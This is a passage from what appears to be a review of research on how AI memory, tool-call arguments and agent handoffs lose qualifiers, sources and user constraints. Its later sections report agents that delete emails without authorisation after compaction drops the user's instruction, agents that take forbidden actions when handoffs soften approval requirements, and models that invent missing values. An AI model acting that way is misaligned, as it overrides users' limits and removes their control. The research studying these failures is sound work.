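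*Manufactured Confidence* also shows how a true remark can cause errors once it is out of date. Kwon created sessions in which someone mentioned Alice's promotion and the conversation then moved on. By the time of the test, Alice had lost the new role. When the same session mentioned the reversal, mem0 and another system, LangMem, both recorded it. When it didn't, both still listed her as an administrator. A model that used these outdated notes to decide on access requests should have refused them all, but it approved 69% with mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's.

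The system never received the correction, so better wording could not have fixed this entirely. The original message would have been just as out of date. But LangMem stored a note that Alice was promoted "last week", which would sound recent whenever a model read it.

### When a report becomes the user's own statement

Losing the source of a claim matters most when the source determines what an assistant may do. If a user says "My home city is Asterhaven", an assistant can reasonably add it to the user's profile. If the assistant finds the same claim in a third-party report while looking up an airline's cancellation policy, it should check before adding it. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that models could store both claims as "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

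Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, contains 350 pairs of conversations like these. In one conversation of each pair, the user states the claim, and in the other it comes only from a tool or the assistant's suggestion. Zhan and colleagues combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing notes, five of them adapted from mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note presented a claim as having more authority than its source gave it. The remaining combination stored none of the 350 claims that the user hadn't made, so it could not make this error.

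The problem is widespread, appearing in 48 of 49 systems, but a system was counted if it stored even one claim without its limits. On average, the models did this in 17.8% of cases, left the claim out in 74.0%, and stored it with its limits intact in 8.2%. They therefore lost the limits of about two thirds of the claims they stored.

### Telling the writer to keep qualifiers

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction to the model that writes the notes. Panthi and colleagues told models to preserve the speaker's tense, convert relative times to dates, and never add words like "currently". The table shows the percentage of "-ing" statements that each model flattened.

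| Writer | Standard prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 56.7 | 46.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 59.4 | 100 |

The same sentence solved the problem for two models but made OLMo flatten every statement. A developer who tested it only on Luna would have missed this.

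Instructions about sources worked better on average. Zhan and colleagues marked the relevant claim and told the models to store it, so that the models couldn't avoid the error by omitting the claim. The models then overstated its authority in 55.8% of cases. When they were also told to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, this fell to 9.9%, and they didn't store fewer claims. But the instructions adapted from LangMem already warned against turning uncertain or reported information into plain fact, and models using them still overstated authority in 16.0% of cases.

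Kwon tried a similar instruction on hearsay about Alice. The later model's wrong approvals fell from 45% to 10%, and the notes still recorded firm claims as firm. A 10% rate would still be too high for a system that controls access.

### Adding labels

A system can store the source of a claim in a separate label instead of relying on the wording of a note. Zhan and colleagues tested this by giving seven models a note and a later task that depended on it. The table shows how often the models acted on a claim when they shouldn't have, and how often they completed the matching task when the user had made the claim.

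| What the model received | Acted wrongly (%) | Completed permitted task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain note | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| Plain note with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| Note that names the source | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| Plain note with an authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| Note that names the source, with an authority label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

With a plain note, the models acted about equally often in both cases, as we would expect if the note did not distinguish them. The general warning made the models more cautious about everything. Only the labels stopped most of the wrong actions without reducing the useful ones.

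In a test that ran from conversation to action, a model had to produce the labels itself. It identified the message that best supported each note, and a fixed rule assigned a label based on who sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% of cases (59 of 350) to 0.0%, while the number of permitted tasks completed rose from 139 to 140. The labels can't restore a claim that the writer left out, which is one reason the system completed only 40% of the permitted tasks.

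Kwon had less success with a simple "unverified" tag beside a flat claim about Alice. With mem0's notes, wrong approvals fell from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. A stronger instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the models passed every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Zhan and colleagues' labels may have worked better because each is tied to specific permitted uses, whereas a model that reads "unverified" must still decide whether the claim is reliable enough to act on.

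Authority labels also record who made a claim, but not how sure they were. If a user writes "I'm probably moving to Leeds" and the memory system stores the note "The user is moving to Leeds", the label would correctly identify the user as the source, but the note would still be missing "probably".

A label can also cover certainty. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) compared notes that had separate labelled lines for the source and certainty with notes that had the same information in brackets. A model then compressed eight notes into 25 or 12 words. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the source or uncertainty survived in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56.1% and 40.8%. A repeat with 60 new claims gave almost the same difference for Haiku.

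Longer bracketed notes didn't help, but stating the source and certainty in full sentences may work about as well as labels. Labels worked poorly when sources disagreed, as when the sales team said that one office owned a client relationship and the account plan listed another. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification in more than two thirds of cases, so labels are a weak safeguard if another model can rewrite them. Losses from repeated summarising are part of the wider problem of context compaction.

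### Keeping the original words

A system that stores messages verbatim avoids the rewriting step. Kwon's control for the Alice experiments did this, keeping each message with its speaker. It never turned a remark into an unattributed fact, while mem0 and LangMem did so every time. The control's result follows from its design, so it is more useful to ask whether models later make better decisions with the original words.

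Panthi and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek V4 Flash write each of 120 facts both as an ordinary note and as a record with the user's exact words, a short version of the fact, the grammatical form and the date. The ordinary notes flattened 99 of the 120 "-ing" statements, but every record kept the user's sentence. The next table shows how often each reader acted without asking, first for plain statements and then for "-ing" statements.

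| What the reader saw | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary note | 58% / 56% | 44% / 44% |
| Full record | 62% / 29% | 62% / 47% |
| Record without the user's words | 55% / 47% | 55% / 53% |
| User's sentence alone | 49% / 28% | 32% / 18% |

The ordinary notes erased the difference between the two kinds of statement, and the full records restored it. Most of the benefit came from the quotation, since a field naming the grammatical form restored only part of the difference.

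The records had a drawback for Gemini, which acted on 47% of the "-ing" statements when it saw the full record but on only 18% when it saw just the user's sentence. The short version of the fact may have made the claim look more settled, even with the original beside it. Panthi and colleagues describe the experiment as exploratory, and it covered one writer and two readers.

Storing a user's exact words takes more space than storing extracted facts, and long transcripts can be hard to search. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) finds that extracted facts make the right memory easier to locate, but warns that storing only those facts permanently loses detail. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) compares extracted notes with short overlapping pieces of the transcript and reports that the original text worked better in long conversations. A system could search short notes and then give the answering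 model the passage they came from.

Keeping a user's qualifier in memory only helps if the answering model takes it into account. In Kwon's access test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never approved a request when the memory described Alice as "probably" an administrator. When it described her as "reportedly" one, both models approved as many requests as when it recorded her role as a fact.

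## Turning vague requests into tool arguments

When a language model operates other software, it often has to turn loose wording into an exact value, which the software then acts on. A memory system can store "about forty" word for word, but a booking form may require an exact number, such as 40.

### What a tool call requires

A tool call is a structured message in which a model names a function in another program and supplies the values, called arguments, that the function needs. The developer describes each tool in a schema, which lists its arguments and what each accepts, such as a date, a number or an option from a fixed list.

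Suppose that on Thursday 3 December 2026, a user is discussing a team lunch that has a £500 budget and writes, "Move it to early next week and trim the budget slightly." The assistant's tool for updating events requires an event number, a date and an amount in pounds. The table shows one way the assistant could turn the request into a tool call.

| User's words | Argument | Values that might fit | Value sent |
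|---|---|---|---|
| "it" | event number | the lunch, or another event in the conversation | 318 |
| "early next week" | date | 7 or 8 December, perhaps 9 December | 2026-12-07 |
| "trim slightly" | amount | perhaps £450 to £490 | 450 |

The date field can't hold "early next week" and the amount field can't hold "slightly less", so to make the call, the model must replace both phrases with specific values. The calendar then shows 7 December and £450, just as it would if the user had chosen those values.

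This isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who says "early next week" has often left the choice of day to the assistant. It causes problems when the value falls outside what the user meant, or when someone later mistakes the model's choice for the user's. For example, a manager who sees £450 might refuse a £470 bill that the user would have accepted.

### Relative dates

If a model has today's date, it can convert the "next week" in "early next week" to exact dates, 7 to 13 December, but the calendar doesn't define where "early" ends.

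Models don't always check the date. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested five models on requests sent after a long break in a conversation. When the prompt left out the date, four reasoning models used a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies, but the fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, used it in only 1 of 42.

Models can also get the conversion wrong. *DiMA* (2025), which describes an assistant for the ride-hailing company DiDi, reports that language models correctly interpreted less than 80% of departure times and less than 60% of arrival times. In DiMA, the model therefore writes "1 week later, Fri", and a separate program works out that for a request made on 28 August 2024, this means 6 September. Newer models may need less help. In *ProEvent*, Li, Pan and Wang (2026) had models maintain a calendar from invented chats. Qwen3-32B sometimes matched weekdays to the wrong dates, an error they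 did not see in GPT-5.1.

Some phrases have several reasonable readings, and better arithmetic can't settle which one the user meant. In *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language* (2025), a model had to turn "this spring" into a start date for a data search, and both 1 March and 20 March were defensible. A developer's instructions can also force a choice. A prompt in *QueryGraph* (2026) tells the model to convert relative dates to numbers and never to output ambiguous text such as "recently". Yet the prompt's own examples leave it unclear whether a range includes its final month. For a request made on 15 February 2026, both "last month" and "past 3 months" end at 02/2026. The "past 3 months" range covers three calendar months only if it includes February, but if "last month" means January, that range must exclude February.

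Tests of tool use tend to avoid these cases. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) allows phrases like "this weekend" in its tasks but requires enough context to make every time unambiguous. *PACE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden conflicts in requests, resolves "next Tuesday" by its most natural interpretation. Such rules make scoring easier, but they leave out requests that two people would match to different days. On a Monday, some speakers use "next Tuesday" to mean tomorrow, and others use it to mean the Tuesday of the following week. No published test appears to measure how models handle "early next week" as a tool argument.

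A model can also respond to an imprecise time by leaving the event out. In one example from ProEvent, the participants had agreed on a date but not a time, and the model failed to add the event to the calendar. Li and colleagues suggest that models may lack a way to handle this uncertainty.

### How much is "slightly"?

In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Daniel Tabach measured how one model turns words like "slightly" into numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled an invented system that divides a worker's time among three tasks. Each request asked it to increase the share for one of them, innovation, and included one of ten intensity words, from "slightly" to "drastically".

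Some requests didn't mention the current share ("Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation"), while others gave it at one of ten levels from 0% to 89%. Tabach ran each version 30 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at 0.7. A few control requests with exact numbers brought the total to 6,620 runs. The model reproduced those numbers correctly, so a faulty connection to the tool doesn't explain the other results.

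#### The word alone

When the request didn't give the current share, the ten words produced only five different median values at temperature 0. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in all 30 of their runs. The five strongest words gave medians from 60% to 70%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly", perhaps because the model took it as advice to keep the share moderate.

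The model therefore distinguished weak words from strong ones but treated the weak words alike. People might not distinguish the weak words consistently either. The 50% value is more worrying, because it is not a slight increase from most starting points. If the share had been 20%, "slightly more" would have multiplied it by two and a half.

#### The word and the starting value

When the request did give the current share, the starting value mattered far more than the word. Tabach measured how much of the variation in the ranked results each factor explained on its own. On a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all of the variation, the starting value scored 0.782 and the word scored 0.079.

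This tenfold gap exaggerates how unstable the words are. The scores describe the final share, which depends on the starting share. If "slightly" always added 5 points and "drastically" always added 20, the final shares would still depend mostly on the starting values, which range from 0% to 89%.

The size of the change is better evidence. When innovation started at 0% or 5%, strong words led to final shares about 40 points higher than weak words did. When it started at 50%, the gap was 5 points. At 75%, all ten words, including "slightly" and "drastically", gave a median of 80%. Some convergence makes sense because a high share has less room to increase, but the remaining 25 points were enough to distinguish a slight increase from a drastic one.

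#### Near the limit

At a starting share of 89%, the model sometimes made no tool call. At temperature 0, it always made a call for the five weakest words and never for "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly". It made a call in 1 run out of 30 for "dramatically" and in 28 for "drastically", usually raising the share slightly, to about 91%. The model may have read "drastically" as "as much as possible".

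When the model failed to act, it replied in text, usually explaining that the shares must add up to 100%. A user could respond to that explanation, but a tool call that sets "slightly more" to 50% gives them no reason to check the value.

#### What the experiment can't show

The experiment covers one model, one invented setting and only requests for an increase, so it doesn't show how a model would handle "trim the budget slightly". It has no human baseline and no request without an intensity word, and Tabach chose the order of the ten words. If Haiku would also have answered "increase innovation" with 50%, the four weak words may have had no effect on its choice. Raising the temperature to 0.7 made the answers more varied but didn't separate the weak words.

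### When a value is missing or unclear

"Slightly" gives the model some guidance, but other requests omit a required value altogether. The model can then ask for the value, use a documented default, infer it from context or invent it. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives its judge the example "Book a flight to Paris". An agent that fills in a departure date fails, because the user never gave one.

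*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine open models on local hardware, each with reasoning switched on and off, using 174 requests that lacked a value required by a biomedical tool. The best of these 18 configurations handled 5.7% of the requests correctly. The models mostly either answered without calling a tool or invented the missing value. One configuration invented the value in 62.1% of cases, and the one that was most accurate on complete requests did so in 27.6%. An invented value may not produce an error message, and every later step of the analysis then depends on it.

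In the agents that Tzanis and Klontzas propose, a program extracts possible values from the request and the schema. A model then chooses one of these values or "not specified", and can't write its own. If a required value is missing, the agent asks the user for it. These agents correctly identified the missing value in 86.2% to 93.7% of the requests.

This design prevents invention but not sharpening, since the agent can still choose 40 when a user writes "about 40 patients".

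#### Ask, assume or carry on

Wen, Dong and colleagues studied the same decision in deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), they removed details from questions and sorted the responses into three groups: those that asked the user for clarification, those that stated an assumption and proceeded, and those that showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The table shows the percentage of responses in each group for one benchmark, ResearchQA, after the researchers removed limits of scope, technical terms and the user's preferences from its questions.

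| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

The agents stated assumptions more often on another benchmark, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of its responses. No agent asked more than 18.1% of the time on any of the three benchmarks. The classification depends on what an agent wrote, so an agent that didn't mention a gap may still have noticed it.

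An answer can be well sourced and still address the wrong question. One question was about a nebulised drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the words about tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs. Across the study, the answers met fewer of the original requirements, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before.

Responses with stated assumptions often lost more quality than responses that showed no awareness of a gap. The stated assumptions may not have caused the loss, because agents may have stated them mainly when a question was especially unclear. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. Stating an assumption also helps the reader spot a wrong interpretation, a benefit that a score for the first answer doesn't measure.

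#### What agents ask about

Agents seem to ask for clarification more readily when they can name what is missing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 instructions for maintaining software systems, which varied in how clearly they specified the action and its target. The agents asked more often as the target became less clear. But as the action became less clear, the rate at which Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in Claude Code rose from 30% to 63%, then fell to 50% for the vaguest instructions.

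Ji and colleagues explain that there is an obvious question to ask when a target is unclear, such as which of three branches to delete, but not when an intention is vague. If they are right, an assistant may be more likely to ask which lunch the user means than how much "slightly" is. The study didn't test vague amounts or times, so this is a guess. It did find that agents acted almost as often when a mistake could affect other people (64.0% of runs) as when it couldn't (65.5%).

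An agent can also complete a task while violating the user's constraints. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or left them out. Unclear constraints reduced the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the original constraints fell by 73.0 points. The compliance score includes rules the agent could not have known, so much of the drop reflects missing information rather than carelessness. Huang and colleagues estimate that even full answers to the questions agents asked would have prevented few of these violations.

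### When an agent may act on an assumption

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for deciding when an agent may go ahead. Every request takes some claims for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that there is only one such reservation. The agent may act if each claim meets at least one of three conditions:

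- **Settled:** what the agent has seen shows that the claim is true.
- **Answered:** the agent raised the doubt with the user, who resolved it or authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

The researchers tested the standard with 36 older agents and three newer models, in tasks where two records matched the user's description. When the search showed one record but gave a count of two, the older agents acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when it listed both records. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra never acted in either case, but they acted in 93% to 100% of runs when the search showed only the first match. Those results gave no sign of a second record, so the fault lies with the search tool.

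Zhao and colleagues' standard for claims about records also works for a sharpened value. Cutting the lunch budget to £450 assumes that a £50 cut counts as "slightly". The assistant can't check this by searching the calendar, because it depends on what the user meant. Unless the user has shown elsewhere how they use the word, the assistant should ask or disclose its choice. The date is easier because, if the user left the day open, the assistant is only assuming that Monday is early in the week, which is plainly true. It can then choose between Monday and Tuesday by checking when people are free.

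The assistant could disclose its changes in one sentence: "I moved the lunch to Monday 7 December and cut the budget from £500 to £450, but I can change either." It must do this while the user can still object. If the tool immediately pays a deposit or emails forty guests, the assistant should ask before using it.

Making an action reversible isn't enough, because the user may not find out there is anything to undo unless the agent discloses its doubt. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a way to undo their actions, agents that had held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted when a second record was counted but not shown, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

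### Formats that can store imprecise values

A tool can accept inexact values, because several established formats can represent approximations, ranges and limits. These include the Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF), which archives and libraries can use; FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records; and TIMEX3, a tag for marking dates and durations in text. The Library of Congress developed EDTF, which is now part of an international date standard.

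| Phrase | Format | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| around 12 March 2027 | EDTF | 2027-03-12~ |
| 7 or 8 December 2026 | EDTF | [2026-12-07,2026-12-08] |
| less than 5 mg | FHIR | value 5, unit mg, comparator < |
| 35 to 45 mg | FHIR | low 35 mg, high 45 mg |
| early next week | TIMEX3 | week 2026-W50, modifier START |
| about three weeks | TIMEX3 | duration P3W, modifier APPROX |
| a few weeks | TIMEX3 | duration PXW |

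In EDTF, "~" marks a date as approximate, "?" marks it as uncertain and "%" marks it as both. The X in the last row stands for an unspecified number, so TIMEX3 can record "a few weeks" without an exact count.

A FHIR quantity has comparators for "less than" and "at least" but none for "about". Storing "about 40 mg" as a range would add boundaries the user never gave. FHIR accepts an age, a period or plain text instead of a date for the start of an illness, so a record can keep a phrase like "sometime last winter" if no date is available.

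Developers of language-model systems have built similar options into their formats. *Memory-T1* (2025) allows "unknown" as the start or end of an event. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a test of calendar arithmetic, accepts an interval, a pair of possible times or a statement that no valid time exists. A pair is the right answer when the clocks go back and 1.30 a.m. happens twice. The labelling rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a memory benchmark, allow a calendar date beside the user's words, as in "yesterday (2026-06-08)", and leave "recently" unchanged if it can't be converted reliably.

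Even with a richer format, the assistant must choose a time for anything that needs a definite one, just as it must give the restaurant a day for the lunch. But the calendar could store the date along with the phrase "early next week" and a label showing that the assistant chose the day. If the restaurant were full on Monday, another model could then move the lunch to Tuesday without treating Monday as the user's requirement.

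### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every vague word would be tiresome. It would also hand back decisions that the user may have wanted to delegate, and a user who writes "slightly" may have no exact figure in mind. A question that proposes a figure, such as "Would £450 be all right?", is easier to answer than "How much is slightly?"

Asking users to confirm too often can also make them answer less carefully. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which the company links to approval fatigue. Most of those actions may have deserved approval, but a user who has already approved fifty is less likely to notice one that should be rejected.

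A simple rule compares the cost of a question with the expected cost of a wrong guess:

ask if p × L > q

Here p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and q is the effort of answering the question. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Monday is the wrong day, and fixing the mistake would take the user 30 minutes. The expected loss is 6 minutes, so it is worth asking a question that takes one minute to answer. If the assistant says which day it chose and the user can change it in one minute, the expected loss is only 0.2 minutes, so it is better to act and tell the user. These numbers are invented, and in practice a model would have to estimate the real ones.

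Several methods from 2026 help a model decide whether to ask the user for clarification. One, from Matsnev's *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), has the model give two scores at each step, one for its confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks for clarification when the second score reaches a threshold. A single confidence score can't distinguish "many shirts fit this description" from "the user didn't give a size", and the agent needs to ask only in the second case. In tests with five models, the separate scores generally identified incomplete requests better than a single score did.

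Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small model to ask useful questions. Its reward is:

reward = average log-probability of the user's true goal after the answer − the same average before the question

The averages cover every piece of text in a written description of the goal. If the typical probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.18. A question that reveals nothing useful gets a reward of about zero, the same as not asking.

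In simulated shopping and airline tasks, the agent's success rate was 15.4% with no questions and 17.8% when the trained model asked 1.3 questions per task. Before training, the same model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the success rate was 14.9%. The gain is small, but it shows that choosing better questions can matter more than asking more of them. The method has a drawback for irreversible actions, because the questioning model intervenes only after the agent has made a tool call.

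*CLEAT* (2026) also trains an agent to ask. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. The test needs both kinds of instruction because an agent that always asked would get a perfect score on the vague ones alone. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes another benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

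These tests mostly classify requests as complete or incomplete. "Trim the budget slightly" is harder to classify, because the assistant has enough information to choose a reasonable amount but not enough to know whether the user would have chosen the same one.

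## Losses when agents compress or hand over a task

A user can prevent many wrong guesses with one instruction, such as "don't book anything until I confirm", but on a long task the agent may have lost that instruction by the time it is ready to book.

### How agents pass work on

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent that works for hours produces far more than fits, because every file it opens and every tool result adds to the history. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the software running the agent typically prompts the model to summarise the work so far when the window is 90–95% full. It then discards the history and continues from the summary. This is called context compaction, and coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex do it automatically.

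A handoff between agents has a similar effect. One agent, such as a reviewer, writes a summary or plan, and another acts on it without seeing everything the first one read. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent checking a polished answer may see no sign of the doubts that came up while another agent produced it.

When an agent compresses or hands over a task, the next reader treats the summary as the whole record, because it usually has nothing else. In the experiments in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), the software didn't repeat the user's request, so the agent knew its task only from the summary. Long-term notes about a user have the same weakness, but a compaction summary directs work already under way, so a missing word can affect the next action.

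### Constraints that disappear

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call side constraints, which are a user's instructions about how to carry out a task that stay in force for later steps. In one example, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah but to show the draft "before sending anything from now on". Without the side constraint, the assistant would still have to email Sarah but would not have to wait for approval.

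In the first experiment, an agent running gpt-oss-120b was asked to suggest emails to delete from an inbox and told "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read), the software compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted some without permission in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost the instruction (37%).

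The agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, so losing the instruction wasn't the only problem. In one session from the main test, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The "continue" message may also have encouraged the agent to act. *Governance Decay* (2026) mentions that another possible cause is prohibitions becoming less effective in long conversations, which can happen even without compaction.

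#### A larger test

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each one into 150 long histories of chats, tool use and web research. Compactors (models or programs that shorten the history) processed these histories, and a model judge checked whether each shortened version still contained the constraint. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the constraints.

Some of these histories were quite artificial, because the researchers joined about 128 separate conversations to make the chats long enough. They normally put the constraint in the first message. It included the words "for the rest of this session", but a person might also overlook an instruction given so many conversations earlier.

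The researchers therefore also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues, where people report software problems and request changes. They paired each constraint with the history of a coding agent that had worked on the issue. No compactor kept more than 36 of the 126 constraints (28.6%).

#### What helped

Users can improve the odds a little through wording and placement:

- **Strict wording:** for one compactor on tool-use histories, adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 24% to 38%. Saying that the constraint applied for the rest of the session raised it to 36%, and doing both gave 37%.
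- **Repetition:** repeating a constraint helped, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions.
- **Late placement:** constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often, although not in the tool-use histories.

Keeping a separate list of constraints worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read only the user's messages and listed any constraints it found, and the software attached this list to the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints. When models had to choose between an answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it, they chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it. In long projects, such a list would also need to drop constraints that the user has withdrawn.

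#### Frontier models and real sessions

Most of the compactors in that study were small or open models, but Salle and colleagues found similar losses with frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and about two were missing after ten compactions.

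In real coding sessions with users, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

These losses may not show up in benchmark scores. For the two models with million-token context windows, compacting more often made little difference to task scores. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover most lost details by rereading its own files, whereas a user's rule may exist only in the deleted conversation.

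### Requirements that become advice

A handoff can also keep a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewer notes that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document to a vendor. The handoff mentions the approval but describes it as "a formality" that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the document anyway.

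The researchers ran 1,296 simulated cases like this with invented business tasks. In every case, the reviewing model had correctly identified the obstacle. A second model call then wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the full policy. The table shows how often the handoff weakened or lost the requirement, and how often the last agent chose a forbidden action.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
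|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0 | 0 |
| Summarised it repeatedly | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Surrounded it with assurances of low risk | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Cited an earlier case or exception | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8 | 0 |

These rates don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers designed most conditions to put pressure on the requirement. The last agent's instructions also stated that a caveat need not stop it from acting. Models still differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning switched on did so in 58.3% of cases.

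In a test of repairs, the last agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of cases when nothing was repaired. Adding only a statement of the missing condition, such as the approval, reduced this to 73.4%. Adding only a label with an instruction to stop reduced it to zero. The agent needed to know what the missing approval meant for its next action, which a summary can omit even when it mentions the approval.

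Instructing the agent to check its authorisation also cut forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6% in another test. But the handoff remained faulty, so it could still mislead a later agent without the same instruction.

### Tentative views that become decisions

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found the opposite change, where something uncertain became firmer. They simulated a request for an 18% discount 150 times, using ten models. At the start, a finance manager is personally inclined to support the discount and says so, but the committee that must approve it has not seen the request. Agents then write a summary, update a customer database, forecast sales and draft an email to the customer.

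Of the 146 first summaries that the judge could assess, 137 (93.8%) left out the manager's hedge, but only 3 (2.1%) misstated whether the discount had approval.

That second error most often began in the customer database (41 runs). The database's status field accepted only four values, and none could express "one manager is inclined to agree, but the committee hasn't been asked". The agent therefore had to choose a value more definite than what it knew, as with a date field in a booking tool.

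In 50 runs, a later agent had to combine the database and the summary when the two disagreed. It adopted the more committal version in 41 runs and the less committal one in 9. It never flagged the conflict, although one question to the committee could have settled it.

The final email misstated the discount's status in 38 of the 150 runs. Later steps stopped the drift in 60 of the 96 cases where the judge found signs of it.

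Agents sent 9 wrong emails in 30 runs, and 5 when told to prefer the less committal version if records disagreed. Adding four fields to the database didn't help. Agents then sent 12 wrong emails in 30 runs, perhaps because a record with more fields filled in looks more official. Chance could easily explain differences this small, and every run concerned the same discount request.

### Facts that outlive their limits

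In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured facts and limits in the same handoffs. They wrote 36 short workplace scenarios, each with about one fact the next agent needed and two limits on how to use or interpret the information. For example, a scheduler might need to know that someone is unavailable, but not that the person is seeing an immigration lawyer. The limits included "for the coordinator only", "do not include in the final report", and hedges such as "not confirmed".

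A model judge scored how well each item was preserved, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The researchers compared ordinary handoffs with handoffs of at most 25 words.

| Model | Limits, ordinary | Limits, 25 words | Facts, ordinary | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.986 | 0.977 |

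With the word limit, between 25% and 39% of the limits disappeared completely, while no facts did. The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the models didn't have to cut much. Part of the gap comes from the study's design, because each scenario was built around a fact the task required. But the loss of limits was even larger in 493 examples from an existing privacy benchmark, where the score for limits fell to 0.28.

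A weakened limit can be almost as harmful as a missing one. In a separate test, GPT-5-mini revealed sensitive information in 44 of 48 outputs when the handoff contained no limit, in 35 when it included "use discretion", and in 2 when it stated explicitly that the information was confidential. A summary that turns "do not tell the client" into "handle with care" therefore loses most of the instruction's effect.

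#### Longer chains

The first handoff often causes most of the damage, though later ones can add to it. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) passed claims through a chain of five agents. The share of outputs judged equivalent to the original claim fell to 74.7% after the first agent and 62.7% by the fifth.

A simple remedy is to write each new summary from the original record rather than from the previous summary. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) attributes most of the loss in its chains to summarising summaries and reports that this remedy removes that loss. For this to work, the system has to keep the record and give the writer access to it.

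### Does one explanation cover both changes?

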